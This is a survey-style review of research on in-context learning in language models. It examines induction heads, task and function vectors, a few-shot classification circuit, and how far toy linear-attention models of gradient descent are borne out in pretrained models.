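When Nafar and colleagues sorted the examples by output, ascending order raised the average prediction and descending order lowered it, as if the models were partly continuing the sequence of outputs. Next-token training may encourage this, since many lists in text are sorted. Training on the core toy task should not, because the order of its examples carries no information.

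### Irregular boundaries in classification

In *Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Nguyen and Grover (2024) used classification to map language models' answers. They gave the models labelled points in a plane and asked for the class of every point on a 50-by-50 grid, one query at a time. The models ranged from a 1.3-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o.

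When a straight line could separate the two classes, standard classifiers produced smooth boundaries, but the language models' maps were fragmented, and neighbouring points often received different labels. Using larger models or adding examples, up to 256, generally improved accuracy but did not make the maps smoother. Changing the order of the examples or the names of the classes also changed the map.

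A classifier that is linear in the two coordinates always has a straight boundary, whether gradient descent or another algorithm fits it. The fragmented maps are therefore strong evidence against an implicit model that is linear in the coordinates, but the implicit model could still be linear in features that the language model computes from tokens. The numbers 4.99 and 5.00 are close together but have different digits, so their features may be far apart, and a smooth function of those features can give very different outputs for the two numbers.

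Some of Zhao and colleagues' other experiments fit this explanation. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 1,000 generated classification tasks, and training its attention layers or token embeddings gave smoother boundaries than training only its output layer. In a modified model that took raw numbers as input, training the new input layers also helped more than training the output layer. But all these versions were trained on classification, so the improvement may not come only from a better representation of numbers. Compression also adds some noise to the original maps, since storing Llama 2 7B's weights with 4 bits instead of 8 flipped answers in regions where the model's predictions were uncertain.

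### Tokens, training data and written reasoning

In the toy setting, a number is an entry in a vector, and doubling the number doubles the entry. A language model receives the number as tokens. For example, Liu and colleagues note that GPT-4o splits 0.1875 into "0", ".", "187" and "5". The model has to convert these tokens into a quantity before it can take a gradient step, then write its prediction one token at a time. Either conversion could cause a large error even if the regression in between were exact.

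Language models may have had some training on regression, because the web contains tables of measurements, exercises with solutions and output from statistical software. Random regression weights prevent a model from recalling the answer to a particular prompt, but it may still have learned what linear data look like. With real datasets, models may also recognise the numbers themselves. Nafar and colleagues suspect this because adding unnamed features improved predictions in a way that did not match the features' importance, except on the admissions data. This evidence is indirect, but it is a reason to prefer newly generated functions.

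Models that reason in writing make the test harder to interpret. In *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), GPT-5 got 97.8 per cent of multiplications right to 15 significant digits with maximal reasoning and 14.2 per cent with minimal reasoning. For standard deviations, the figures were 34.4 and 3.8 per cent.

A model with this ability could write out the least-squares formula and work through it, and one with access to code could call a regression routine. Researchers would then learn little from its prediction about what attention layers do with the examples. Vacareanu and colleagues reduced this problem by allowing only a number as the reply. A forward pass may still be able to do regression despite the low scores without reasoning, because regression rarely needs 15 correct digits.

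### From matching errors to identifying an algorithm

Two methods can have the same error and still make different predictions. If the correct answer is 6 and one method predicts 5 while the other predicts 7, both are off by 1. Comparing their predictions on each prompt would reveal the difference, but most of these studies report average errors.

A model may also be able to imitate several algorithms. *Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs* (2023) tested language models on Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are all true or false. The models roughly matched or beat nearest-neighbour prediction, and GPT-4 did slightly better than it even with 15 inputs. In a separate experiment, a frozen GPT-2 model reproduced the nearest-neighbour algorithm's answers almost perfectly. This shows that GPT-2's layers can support the algorithm, but not which algorithm language models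 use when given an ordinary prompt.

Tracking how a model's predictions change with each new example gives much more information than measuring only its final error. *Density estimation with LLMs* (2024) did this for LLaMA models that had to infer a probability distribution from samples. It compared their successive estimates with kernel density estimation, which places a small bump on each observed value and adds the bumps together. It adjusted the width and shape of the bumps to imitate LLaMA, and a method fitted this way needs a further test on new data.

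Researchers could change one example output in the prompt at a time and measure how far the prediction moves, as in the first table. They could also rescale the inputs or move the query. Together, these tests could rule out nearest neighbours, simple averages and a single gradient step with a fixed learning rate, but they could not distinguish least squares from gradient descent that has converged. For that, researchers have to look at the computation inside the model.

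## What mechanisms for in-context learning have been found inside language models?

If a language model learned from demonstrations by gradient descent, its layers would contain an implicit model and improve it step by step. In the toy construction, layer $\ell$ adds

$$\frac{h}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i^{(\ell)}\,\big(x_i^\top x_q\big)$$

to the prediction for the query $x_q$, where $r_i^{(\ell)}$ is the error that the implicit model still makes on demonstration i. Each demonstration therefore counts in proportion to its remaining error and its similarity to the query. A language model would probably use learned features instead of raw inputs, but the errors should still exist somewhere near the demonstrations and shrink from layer to layer.

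Interpretability researchers, who study the computations inside trained networks, have rarely searched for this pattern. They have mostly looked for the parts of a model responsible for its performance on few-shot prompts (prompts with a few demonstrations), and then studied what those parts do.

### Induction heads

An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated sequences. Suppose a model splits the name "Dalloway" into the tokens "Dal" and "loway", and the name has already appeared once. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how two heads in different layers predict "loway" when "Dal" comes up again:

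1. A head in an earlier layer copies information about the previous token into each token. The vector at "loway" now also records that "Dal" came before it.
2. At the second "Dal", the induction head searches for positions whose record matches the current token, and attends to "loway".
3. It copies the token it finds there, which makes "loway" more probable as the next token.

A single layer can't do this, because the search in step 2 uses the records from step 1. The toy models needed a similar copying step when x and y arrived as separate tokens.

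Tracing these steps through the weights is difficult in large models, so Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their behaviour. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, an induction head must attend to the token that followed the current one last time and raise the predicted probability that it comes next. They also hypothesise that these heads match similar tokens as well as identical ones, and that they account for most in-context learning in large models.

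To test whether induction heads account for most in-context learning, Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers during training and removed heads more than 50,000 times. Induction heads formed early in training, at the same point as a sudden improvement in in-context learning. When they changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement changed to match. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced in-context learning. They rate the evidence for the claim as strong and causal in small attention-only models, medium and causal in small models with MLPs, and medium but only correlational in large models.

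"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. A model can do well on this measure by repeating names and phrases from earlier in the text, without learning any task from demonstrations.

### Task vectors and function vectors

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) proposed in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* that a model compresses the demonstrations into a single vector, which then determines what the model does with the query. To extract this task vector, researchers run the model on a prompt like the one about capitals and record the vector at the last separator, such as the colon after the query. They then give the model a different query without demonstrations and replace the vector at the same position and layer with the recorded one. If the recorded vector encodes the task, the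 model should complete "Peru:" with "Lima".

A task vector's effect depends on the layer, so researchers have to search for a good one. For example, *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2024) collected vectors from 100 prompts with 60 demonstrations each, then tested each layer on 100 queries. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) counts a task vector as successfully formed only if the model performs better with the vector than with no demonstrations, and nearly as well as it does with demonstrations.

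In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), Todd, Li and colleagues traced similar information to individual attention heads. They averaged each head's output at the last token over many prompts for the same task. They then shuffled the answers in the demonstrations, so that the prompt no longer showed the task, and replaced one head's output with its average from the intact prompts. They scored each head's contribution by how much this raised the probability of the correct answer. The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the highest-scoring heads, and adding it to the model's hidden state on an unrelated prompt can make the model perform the task.

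Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested function vectors on about 40 tasks in 12 models. Adding the vector to a shuffled prompt restored most of the accuracy the model had with intact demonstrations, except in Pythia 2.8B. However, different sets of heads can produce a function vector. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) selected heads by a different method, and on one task only two of its ten heads were also in the original method's set. The vector from the new set scored 0.40, compared with 0.27 for the original.

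These vectors resemble an implicit model in that both summarise the demonstrations in a form that works for many queries. But in the toy construction, the query token receives only the product of the implicit model's weights and the query, not the weights themselves. With the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), a learning rate of 0.4 and the query 3, the layer adds 6. If we moved this update to the query 5, the answer would still be 6, when it should be 10. The linear attention construction therefore does not predict a transferable task vector at that position. Gradient descent could still produce one if the model stored the weights themselves in the last token and applied them in later layers.

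### Removing each kind of head

Yin and Steinhardt also compared induction heads with function-vector heads by removing them from Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They removed each head by replacing its output with its average across tasks, then measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten demonstrations per prompt.

Induction heads and function-vector heads are mostly distinct. In seven of the 12 models, no head was in the top 2 per cent on both scores, and in the others the overlap was 5 to 15 per cent. But the scores are correlated. In most models, the top function-vector heads were around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and vice versa.

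This correlation affects the results of removing heads. When Yin and Steinhardt removed the heads with the highest scores, accuracy fell for both kinds, but it fell more for function-vector heads. They then removed induction heads while keeping the top function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, this reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still caused a large drop. In the 70-million-parameter model, the two kinds mattered about equally.

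In models with more than 345 million parameters, however, removing induction heads affected the loss measure that Olsson and colleagues used more than removing function-vector heads did, although the difference shrank as models got larger. The two groups' findings are therefore compatible, since induction heads help a model use a long text and function-vector heads help it perform a task from demonstrations.

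The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads, because the researchers selected them by their effect on few-shot answers but selected induction heads by their attention to random tokens. Using different tasks for selection and testing reduces this bias. More importantly, the term "function-vector head" describes what a head's output does, not how the head computes it, so such a head could in principle be taking a gradient step.

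In checkpoints of the Pythia models, induction heads appeared abruptly at about step 1,000 of 143,000, while function-vector heads emerged gradually from about step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, but Yin and Steinhardt found no heads that changed in the opposite direction. They suggest that induction heads are precursors to the more complex function-vector heads. The toy experiment showed a similar order, in which the first layer learned to copy shortly before the model matched one gradient step. This similarity is only weak evidence that language models learn in context by gradient descent, because almost any method that learns from pairs has to combine the two members of each pair first.

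### How the demonstrations add up

A gradient step is a sum over demonstrations, and Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* that function vectors are approximately sums over demonstrations too. They worked mainly with Gemma 2 2B. They extracted a separate vector for each demonstration by letting the last token attend only to that demonstration and the query. A weighted sum of these vectors had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 with the function vector of the whole prompt. Inserting the sum into prompts without demonstrations had most of the effect of inserting the original vector. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) had conjectured a similar linear combination for task vectors.

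The weights in this sum differ from those of the gradient-descent rule, which gives more weight to demonstrations similar to the query. On ordinary tasks, the heads mostly gave more attention to recent demonstrations. On ambiguous prompts, they gave more attention to demonstrations that identify the task. In a past-tense task, for example, "go" and "went" identify the task, but "put" and its past tense "put" could also be an example of copying. In one such experiment, the three unambiguous demonstrations out of ten received 32 per cent of the attention when information could not pass between demonstrations, and 61 per cent when it could.

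Wang and colleagues present this preference as a contrast with the theory of linear regression. It contradicts the similarity term, but the error term would partly predict it. If the implicit model starts by copying the input, it makes no error on "put", so that pair should contribute nothing to the next step, while "went" should contribute a great deal. A Bayesian deciding between the two tasks would also learn nothing from "put", so the preference alone can't distinguish the accounts.

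Wang and colleagues let the demonstrations affect one another through only the queries and keys, or only the values. Interaction through the queries and keys improved the function vectors more, and more consistently. This is evidence against the original toy construction, in which errors are part of the values and plain gradient descent leaves the keys unchanged. It is not necessarily evidence against GD++, which also changes the inputs and therefore the keys.

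### A circuit for few-shot classification

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) traced a complete few-shot task through three base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters: Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. The prompts contained up to 12 short sentences, each followed by an arbitrary label, so that "foo" might follow pleasant remarks and "bar" complaints. The model may already be able to recognise a complaint, but it cannot know in advance which label goes with complaints.

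In Gao and Gao's account, the model turns the demonstrations into a lookup table. About 20 heads in the middle layers of Qwen3-4B write the class of each sentence into the label token that follows it. Two other heads compute the class of the query. In the upper layers, about 90 heads, which Gao and Gao call readers, attend to the labels whose stored class matches the query's and copy them. The readers resemble induction heads, except that they match a class instead of a literal token.

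Gao and Gao tested this with pairs of prompts that differed in only one respect, moving keys or values from one prompt to the other. They measured how this changed the margin, the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the wrong one. The table shows the results for the eight most selective readers in Qwen3-4B.

| Change between the two prompts | Total effect on the margin | Effect through the readers' keys | Effect through their values |
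|---|---|---|---|
| "foo" and "bar" exchanged throughout | −7.18 | +0.56 | −2.16 |
| One sentence replaced with one of the other class | −2.87 | −0.55 | +0.10 |

The identity of the label therefore affects the answer through the values, while the class of the sentence affects it mainly through the keys. Replacing a sentence with another of the same class and length hardly changed the answer. No single reader head was essential, but removing 20 of them lowered the margin by 0.74. Removing 20 random heads had almost no effect.

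The circuit also contains parts we would not expect if the model were doing gradient descent. Some heads suppress the most recent label, which counteracts a bias towards recent demonstrations. Others detect whether any label has occurred twice. If none has, the reader heads mostly attend to the first token and retrieve nothing useful. Qwen3-4B gave the correct label about 20 per cent of the time with one demonstration per class, 60 to 80 per cent with two and 96 per cent with six. A gradient step would start to use the mapping after one demonstration of each class.

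This gate seems to depend on the training data. Gao and Gao trained small transformers from scratch on a similar task, and none developed a gate when a label that occurred once was as reliable as a repeated one. When they made the correct answer predictable only if labels repeated, a gate appeared in all four models that learned the task. This suggests that a model trained on text might need a mechanism that a toy model lacks, because many texts contain patterns that do not continue.

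The account is incomplete. Qwen3-4B kept about 60 per cent of its margin when 79 heads were active at the query and the rest had average or substitute outputs. A formula for the readers' attention, fitted to prompts with 12 demonstrations, failed on prompts with 18. The connection between repeated labels and the gate had the expected effect on answers only in Qwen3-4B. The experiments mainly cover tasks with two classes and one-word labels, so they do not show that the same circuit handles translation or regression.

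### Is copying a form of gradient descent?

Gao and Gao conclude that they found no step resembling a gradient update. Yet the readers they identify in the model sum the labels, weighting each by how well its demonstration matches the query, and a single gradient step from zero does the same. Von Oswald and colleagues had already suggested that induction heads could be a special case of in-context gradient descent, though they also described their own mechanism as significantly different from copying.

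The special case is easy to derive. Give every token its own coordinate, so that two different tokens have an inner product of zero. The implicit model has to predict each token in the text from the one before it, which provides N training pairs. Starting from zero, one gradient step produces

$$W_1 = \frac{h}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} n_i\, p_i^\top ,$$

where $p_i$ is a token and $n_i$ is the token that followed it. Multiplying this matrix by "Dal" selects the pairs that begin with "Dal". If "loway" followed twice and "las" once, their scores are 2h/N and h/N. An induction head with linear attention computes the same scores by matching and copying.

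Like kernel smoothing, copying is the same computation as a single step of gradient descent from zero. Copying and gradient descent make different predictions only if the model takes more steps.

| | Copying, or one step from zero | Several gradient steps |
|---|---|---|
| The value at a demonstration contains | its label | the error that remains |
| A demonstration that the model already predicts correctly | counts fully | no longer contributes |
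| Changing another demonstration's label | leaves the value unchanged | can change the value |

A small example shows how copying and gradient descent could give different predictions. Let the first feature mean "complaint" and the second "about food". The demonstrations are a complaint, with features (1, 0), and a complaint about food, (1, 1), both with the output 1. The query is a friendly remark about food, (0, 1). Copying moves the prediction towards 1, because the query resembles the second demonstration. The first step of gradient descent also moves it towards 1, but with enough steps gradient descent reaches the weights (1, 0) and correctly predicts 0, because the first demonstration shows that being a complaint is enough to explain the output.

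Gao and Gao's data partly test whether these heads work with errors. They replaced a demonstration's sentence with one of the other class, so the demonstration no longer fitted the rest of the prompt. If the model were doing gradient descent, this demonstration should have a larger error after several steps, and its value should change. The effect through the readers' values was only +0.10, against −0.55 through the keys, which suggests that these heads mainly look up labels and do not work with errors. The small positive effect has the sign that an error term would give it, because a larger error would strengthen the pull towards the demonstration's own label. But other changes in the values could also produce it, and Gao and Gao did not test the error explanation.

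Adding demonstrations is less informative. One reader's attention to the matching labels was 0.18 when there were six and 0.19 when there were nine. An ordinary sum would have grown by half, but the toy construction divides by the number of demonstrations, so its output would also stay level if the proportion of matching demonstrations stayed the same.

What the model fails to learn does not distinguish the two accounts either. Gao and Gao found that features such as the third letter of a word never became usable keys, however many demonstrations the prompt contained. Gradient descent on fixed features would have the same limitation, because it can only reweight features that the model already computes.

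### What researchers have not looked for

None of these studies measured an implicit model's error on each demonstration and followed it through the layers. Averaging a head's output over many prompts would probably hide such errors, because they differ from prompt to prompt and largely cancel out. The search for function-vector heads also focuses on the last token, whereas the toy construction stores the errors at the demonstrations.

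The tasks also make gradient descent harder to find. Naming capitals requires a model to recognise a familiar relation, and the main classification experiments require it to match two known classes with two labels. A lookup is enough for both, so later gradient steps would have little to correct. A regression prompt with overlapping inputs would be a better test, but the circuit studies described here did not trace one through a pretrained model. Model size may also matter, since the growing gap between function-vector heads and induction heads shows that a mechanism's importance can change with size. Yin and Steinhardt tested models with at most 7 billion parameters, and Gao and Gao tested models with at most 8 billion.

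Researchers could change the output of one demonstration and record how the values at later demonstrations change. If the model is correcting errors, the values should change most for demonstrations with similar inputs, and with the opposite sign to the change in the output. Inserting the altered values into the model's run on the original prompt would show whether the model uses them to answer the query.

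## Which predictions from the toy models have been confirmed in language models?

A toy model can be useful even if language models work differently inside, as long as both show the same effects. The best evidence that they do comes when researchers derive an effect from the toy model and then find it in a language model, where nobody had looked for it. A toy model that reproduces a known effect provides weaker evidence, because many other models could do the same. In either case, a rival explanation, such as recognition of a familiar task, may predict the same effect.

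### Training with Adam and SGD

Transformers are hard to train with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small batch of data and uses one learning rate for every weight. Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, works much better. For convolutional networks, an older design used for images, the difference is small. In *Linear Attention Is (Maybe) All You Need (To Understand Transformer Optimization)*, Ahn, Yun and colleagues (2023) looked for the same pattern in linear transformers trained on regression. Their main model had three layers and no MLPs, and each prompt contained 20 demonstrations with five inputs each.

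In linear transformers, Adam reduced the loss faster than SGD in all three versions of the task. The gradient noise, the difference between a batch's gradient and the average gradient, was heavy-tailed, so extreme values were much more common than in a normal distribution. The curvature of the loss also resembled that of full transformers. Optimisation is harder when the largest curvature is many times the median. This ratio was 1.6 to 9.6 times as high with SGD as with Adam in the linear transformers, compared with 1.4 to 3.5 times in earlier measurements on three layers of a full transformer. The curvature along the path of training was also lower with Adam in both kinds of transformer.

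Ahn and colleagues reproduced known results rather than predicting new ones. The results for full transformers all came from earlier papers, and the team chose three layers and five inputs because this was the simplest set-up that reproduced all of them.

The toy model is more useful for controlled experiments. When Ahn and colleagues made the inputs heavy-tailed, the gradient noise became more heavy-tailed and training slowed down, but Adam's relative advantage hardly changed. This agrees with earlier experiments on full transformers, in which Adam kept its advantage even when each step used all the data, which eliminates batch noise. Adam's advantage also grew as the linear transformers went from two layers to eight. This could be tested on language models of different depths, but the paper doesn't do so. These results concern how training changes a transformer's weights, so they tell us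 little about what the trained model does with demonstrations.

### Larger models and wrong labels

Jerry Wei's group found that large language models follow reversed labels more readily than small ones. In *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024) tried to explain this with a single layer of linear attention. They represented model size by the rank r of the layer's query-key matrix, which limits how many directions of the input the layer can use. The best layer of rank r keeps only the r directions in which the inputs vary most. A larger layer therefore picks up weaker signals, but also more noise.

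Suppose the correct answer depends only on the r strongest directions. If the layer was trained on long prompts, raising its rank to r′ increases the expected squared error by about

$$\frac{r'-r}{M}\,\big(S + \sigma^2\big),$$

where M is the number of demonstrations, S is the variance of the noiseless targets and σ² is the variance of the label noise. With 16 demonstrations and S = 1, eight useless directions add 0.5 to the error if the labels are clean and 1 if σ² = 1.

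A similar effect occurs in a nonlinear toy model, where size is the number of attention heads. When 4 of the 64 features are important, the small model picks up three-sevenths as much noise as the large one.

Shi and colleagues tested this idea on Llama models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They gave the models 16 demonstrations from each of five classification datasets and reversed a growing share of the labels. The larger models were more accurate when the labels were correct. As more labels were reversed, the larger models' accuracy fell sharply, while the small models' accuracy stayed flat and was seldom worse than guessing.

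Neither toy model explains why small Llama models would keep their answers when every label is reversed while large ones change them. The result resembles what the theory predicts, but the theory is about random noise, and reversing every label is not random. In the linear layer, every term in the prediction is multiplied by a label, so reversing all the labels reverses the answer at any rank. In the nonlinear model, the heads form pairs with opposite weights, and the outputs of each pair add up to an absolute value, so reversing all the labels changes nothing at any size.

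Jerry Wei's group proposed that large models override their prior knowledge when the demonstrations contradict it, while small models rely on it. This explanation also accounts for the flat curves. The toy models can't capture this effect because they have no prior knowledge of which label is right.

Another experiment by Shi and colleagues is closer to their theory. They added an irrelevant sentence to examples from a sentiment dataset and measured attention in the final layer. Llama 2 13B attended mainly to the relevant sentence, while Llama 2 70B attended to both. The theory predicts this difference because larger models cover more features, and prior knowledge about labels doesn't obviously explain it. But the experiment compared only two models on 100 prompts, so it is limited evidence about the effect of model size.

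### Mappings that run both ways

*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* analyses linear transformers trained on demonstrations with three tokens each: an input, an arrow and an output. The arrow token can collect a weighted sum of the demonstrations, which then works as a task vector. The paper predicts that inserting this vector into a prompt without demonstrations will act like adding a single demonstration with input $\bar{x}$ and output $\bar{y}$.

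One gradient step from zero on a single demonstration gives an implicit model proportional to $\bar{y}\,\bar{x}^\top$, which has rank one. A rank-one model W can't swap two words, turning x into y and y into x, unless x is y or −y. Every output of W is a multiple of the same vector, so x = cy for some number c. Applying W to both sides gives y = cx, so c² = 1.

Task vectors are predicted to fail on tasks that mix a mapping with its inverse, such as "a → A, B → b". The researchers tested this on Llama-7B with ten demonstrations. The table gives accuracy in per cent for each direction separately and then for a mixture of both.

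| Task | Ordinary prompt, each direction | Task vector, each direction | Ordinary prompt, mixed | Task vector, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower and upper case | 100, 100 | 91, 99 | 100 | 55 |
| English and French | 83, 82 | 84, 70 | 54 | 35 |
| Present and past tense | 98, 99 | 91, 96 | 52 | 33 |
| Singular and plural | 88, 94 | 78, 89 | 76 | 51 |
| Copying letters | – | – | 100 | 98 |
| Antonyms | – | – | 83 | 73 |

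On the mixed upper- and lower-case task, the model is perfectly accurate with an ordinary prompt, but with a task vector it produces the right letter and gets the case wrong almost half the time. The results on the other mixed tasks are less clear, because ordinary prompting also becomes much less accurate. The researchers explain the two exceptions as the cases y = x and y = −x.

Taken literally, however, the argument also rules out tasks on which task vectors succeed. A rank-one matrix turns every input into a multiple of the same vector, so it couldn't capitalise 26 different letters, or even copy them, yet the task vectors did both with more than 90 per cent accuracy. Llama-7B must already be able to capitalise a letter, and the vector must mainly indicate that it should do so.

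That suggests a simpler explanation, task recognition, in which a task vector can indicate only one familiar task. It would then work for capitalising and for lower-casing, but not for a mixture of the two. It should also work for the two exceptions, copying and finding antonyms, because each is a single familiar task. The linear theory was still useful because it suggested the experiment, which revealed a limitation that previous studies of task vectors had missed.

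The idea that a task vector acts like one demonstration is only roughly right. On linguistic tasks, Llama-13B reached 85 per cent accuracy with a task vector alone and 56 per cent with one real demonstration. On mixed tasks, the figures were 51 and 45 per cent. Another idea from the theory was to insert a vector at every arrow in a few-shot prompt instead of only the last. This raised accuracy on mixed tasks by 1.3 to 2.1 percentage points, but each vector came from its own prompt, so the model also had access to more demonstrations.

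### Fine-tuning without losing in-context learning

Fine-tuning a language model to do a task without demonstrations can make it worse at learning from them. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning*, Lee, Sohn and Lee (2026) used linear attention to work out why this happens and how to prevent it.

A pretrained attention layer uses its query-key matrix to compare inputs. If fine-tuning on one regression task without demonstrations can change every weight, the layer can reach the lowest possible error by storing the task's weights in the value matrix and no longer comparing inputs. Demonstrations then make its predictions worse, even on the same task, because with many of them the output becomes an average over the prompt that tends to zero. If fine-tuning changes only the value matrix, the layer can still compare inputs and keeps most of its ability to learn from demonstrations.

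For example, take five inputs, a noise variance of 0.1 and targets whose noiseless part has a variance of 1. On the fine-tuned task, the theory gives these errors:

| Training | No demonstrations | Unlimited demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 1.10 | 0.10 |
| Fine-tuning all the matrices | 0.10 | 1.10 |
| Fine-tuning the value matrix | 0.32 | 0.11 |

The theory also covers a third method, which trains the value matrix both with and without demonstrations. This method should improve performance on the target task but harm it on very different tasks.

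Lee and colleagues tested these predictions on one language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They fine-tuned it on humanities questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, then measured its accuracy with and without seven demonstrations.

| Matrices fine-tuned | Humanities, no demonstrations | Humanities, seven demonstrations | STEM, seven demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6 | 70.1 | 71.8 |
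| Query, key and value | 69.3 | 66.1 | 66.7 |
| Value | 70.2 | 67.8 | 71.4 |
| Key | 66.4 | 69.1 | 74.1 |
| Value, also trained with demonstrations | 69.6 | 68.4 | 65.3 |

Several results are in the predicted direction. After full fine-tuning, demonstrations lowered accuracy on the humanities questions. Tuning only the value matrix preserved more few-shot accuracy than full fine-tuning on both subjects in the table, and it improved accuracy without demonstrations at least as much. Adding demonstrations to the training helped slightly on the humanities but lowered accuracy on STEM by six points.

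The results for the key matrix fit the prediction less well. If the query-key matrix contains the ability to learn from demonstrations, changing the keys should do more damage than changing the values. In Qwen, changing the keys did less damage and even raised few-shot accuracy on STEM. Tuning the keys also taught the model less about the target task, so it may have done less damage only because it changed the model less.

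Ordinary forgetting could explain much of the pattern in the table, because tuning one matrix changes fewer weights than tuning three, whichever matrix it is. The last method also cut accuracy on STEM without demonstrations from 70.7 to 52.3 per cent, so not all of the damage was to in-context learning.

In-context learning is hard to measure on MMLU because the model may already know the answers, so Lee and colleagues also asked the model to estimate how many words each question contained, choosing from four ranges. Without fine-tuning or demonstrations, it was right 27 per cent of the time, close to chance. With seven demonstrations, the value-tuned model reached 47.8 per cent and the fully tuned one 46.6 per cent. Lee and colleagues describe this small difference as supportive rather than conclusive.

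### A prediction that fails for short prompts

The same theory also predicts that a linear layer trained on long, noiseless prompts with d equally variable inputs does worse with 1 to d − 2 demonstrations than with none. With 20 inputs, anywhere from 1 to 18 demonstrations would be worse than none. This happens because the mismatch in prompt length described earlier makes the learning rate too high.

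On many tasks, language models improve sharply after the first demonstration, unlike regression models. In the task-vector experiments, Llama-13B averaged about 10 per cent accuracy without demonstrations and between 45 and 74 per cent with one, depending on the type of task. A single example shows the format and often the task, which is information a regression model already has from training.

The failure means that we can't apply the learning curve of a layer trained at one fixed length to language models. It doesn't refute linear attention as a model of longer prompts, though. Lee and colleagues note that the effect may disappear if pretraining also includes short prompts, and text contains contexts of every length.

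### A preference for simple rules

Demonstrations are often compatible with more than one rule. Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Occam's Razor*, studied which one a transformer applies. They trained GPT-2-style models, not linear attention, on a mixture of simple and complex tasks. In the regression tasks, the output depends on only the first half of the inputs if the task is simple and on all of them if it is complex.

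With two inputs and a single demonstration, x = (1, 1) and y = 2, the simple rule has weights (2, 0), but the weights (1, 1) fit equally well. For the query (1, 0), the simple rule predicts 2 and the other predicts 1. When there were 10 or 20 inputs and too few demonstrations to determine the weights, the trained transformers' predictions were closer to those of the simple rule.

Deora and colleagues explain this as Bayesian inference. A complex class of rules spreads its probability over more possibilities, so it gives less probability to any particular data that a simple class can also explain. They show the same effect for Markov chains, where the next symbol depends on the previous s symbols. With V symbols and a sequence of length T, the approximate penalty on the log-probability is

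$$\frac{V^s(V-1)}{2}\,\log T .$$

For two symbols and a sequence of length 300, the penalty favours a chain that uses only the previous symbol over one that uses the previous three by a factor of 27 million. If each symbol really depends on the previous three, the second chain's better fit outweighs the penalty once the sequence is long enough.

The preference depends on the training data, since transformers trained only on complex tasks did not show it. Gradient descent alone would not produce it either. In the regression example, it starts from zero, moves both weights equally and ends at (1, 1), the complex solution. This toy result therefore favours the Bayesian account over plain gradient descent.

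The only test on a pretrained model used GPT-4, with 50 prompts containing strings of five to seven bits. The simple rule was to copy the first bit, and the complex rule was to take the majority of three chosen bits. When both rules fitted all the demonstrations, GPT-4 mostly copied the first bit of the query.

A linear learner would do the same. In these prompts, the first bit predicts the label perfectly, while the other three each predict it only partly. With enough demonstrations, least squares puts all the weight on the first bit, and gradient descent on the same loss converges to that solution. So the test can't distinguish a Bayesian preference for simplicity from linear regression.

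Deora and colleagues also wanted to show that GPT-4 can learn the more complex majority rule. They used demonstrations on which the two rules disagreed, and GPT-4's answers then agreed more with the majority rule. But if the rules disagree on every example, the correct label is always the opposite of the first bit, for the query as well as the demonstrations. GPT-4 could therefore have solved these prompts by flipping the first bit, without computing a majority.

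### Longer training and the loss of in-context learning

Raventós and colleagues found that some toy models trained on few tasks learn in context, then partly lose that ability as they start to recall their training tasks. If training on text had the same effect, a language model trained for long enough could get worse at new tasks while its training loss continued to fall.

The trend in that experiment implies that a hundred times as many training tasks would delay the reversal only about ninefold. But we can't calculate when to expect a reversal in a language model, because we have no way to count the tasks in text. The toy result also predicts no reversal above the task-diversity threshold.

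Shen and colleagues found that GPT-J's in-context learning was stable across checkpoints, which is weak evidence against a rapid decline. But the interval between the first and last checkpoints was less than a fifth of the training completed by the last one, and the toy models also predict stable in-context learning if text is diverse enough.

A better test would be to train copies of one language model on corpora of different variety, repeating each corpus many times. At each checkpoint, researchers would measure performance on tasks with arbitrary labels, which the model can't recall from training. If the toy result holds, in-context learning should decline first in the model trained on the least varied corpus. Ordinary overfitting could also make a model worse, so researchers would have to check that the training loss continued to fall and that the model was increasingly recalling familiar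 tasks.

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) uses the local learning coefficient to compare the whole course of training in transformers trained on text and transformers trained on in-context linear regression. The coefficient applies to both kinds of model and is low when the loss landscape is highly degenerate, which roughly means that the weights can change in many ways without affecting the loss. The architectures differ, since the regression models have MLPs and the language models do not. Finding stages in both would show that they develop in similar ways, but to test a prediction, researchers would have to use the regression model to predict which change should come next in the language model.

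### What the successes have in common

The confirmed predictions concern the direction of an effect, not its size. They are that tuning only the value matrix does less damage than tuning everything, and that task vectors work less well on mixed mappings. None of these studies took a number from the toy model and found the same number in a language model.

The confirmed predictions also depend on general properties of attention. Keys determine how much weight each demonstration gets and values determine what it contributes, whatever algorithm the layers run. A single vector can hold only limited information about a task, whether it summarises a gradient step or identifies something the model already knows. Linear attention can therefore be a source of good experiments on language models without being evidence that they learn by gradient descent.

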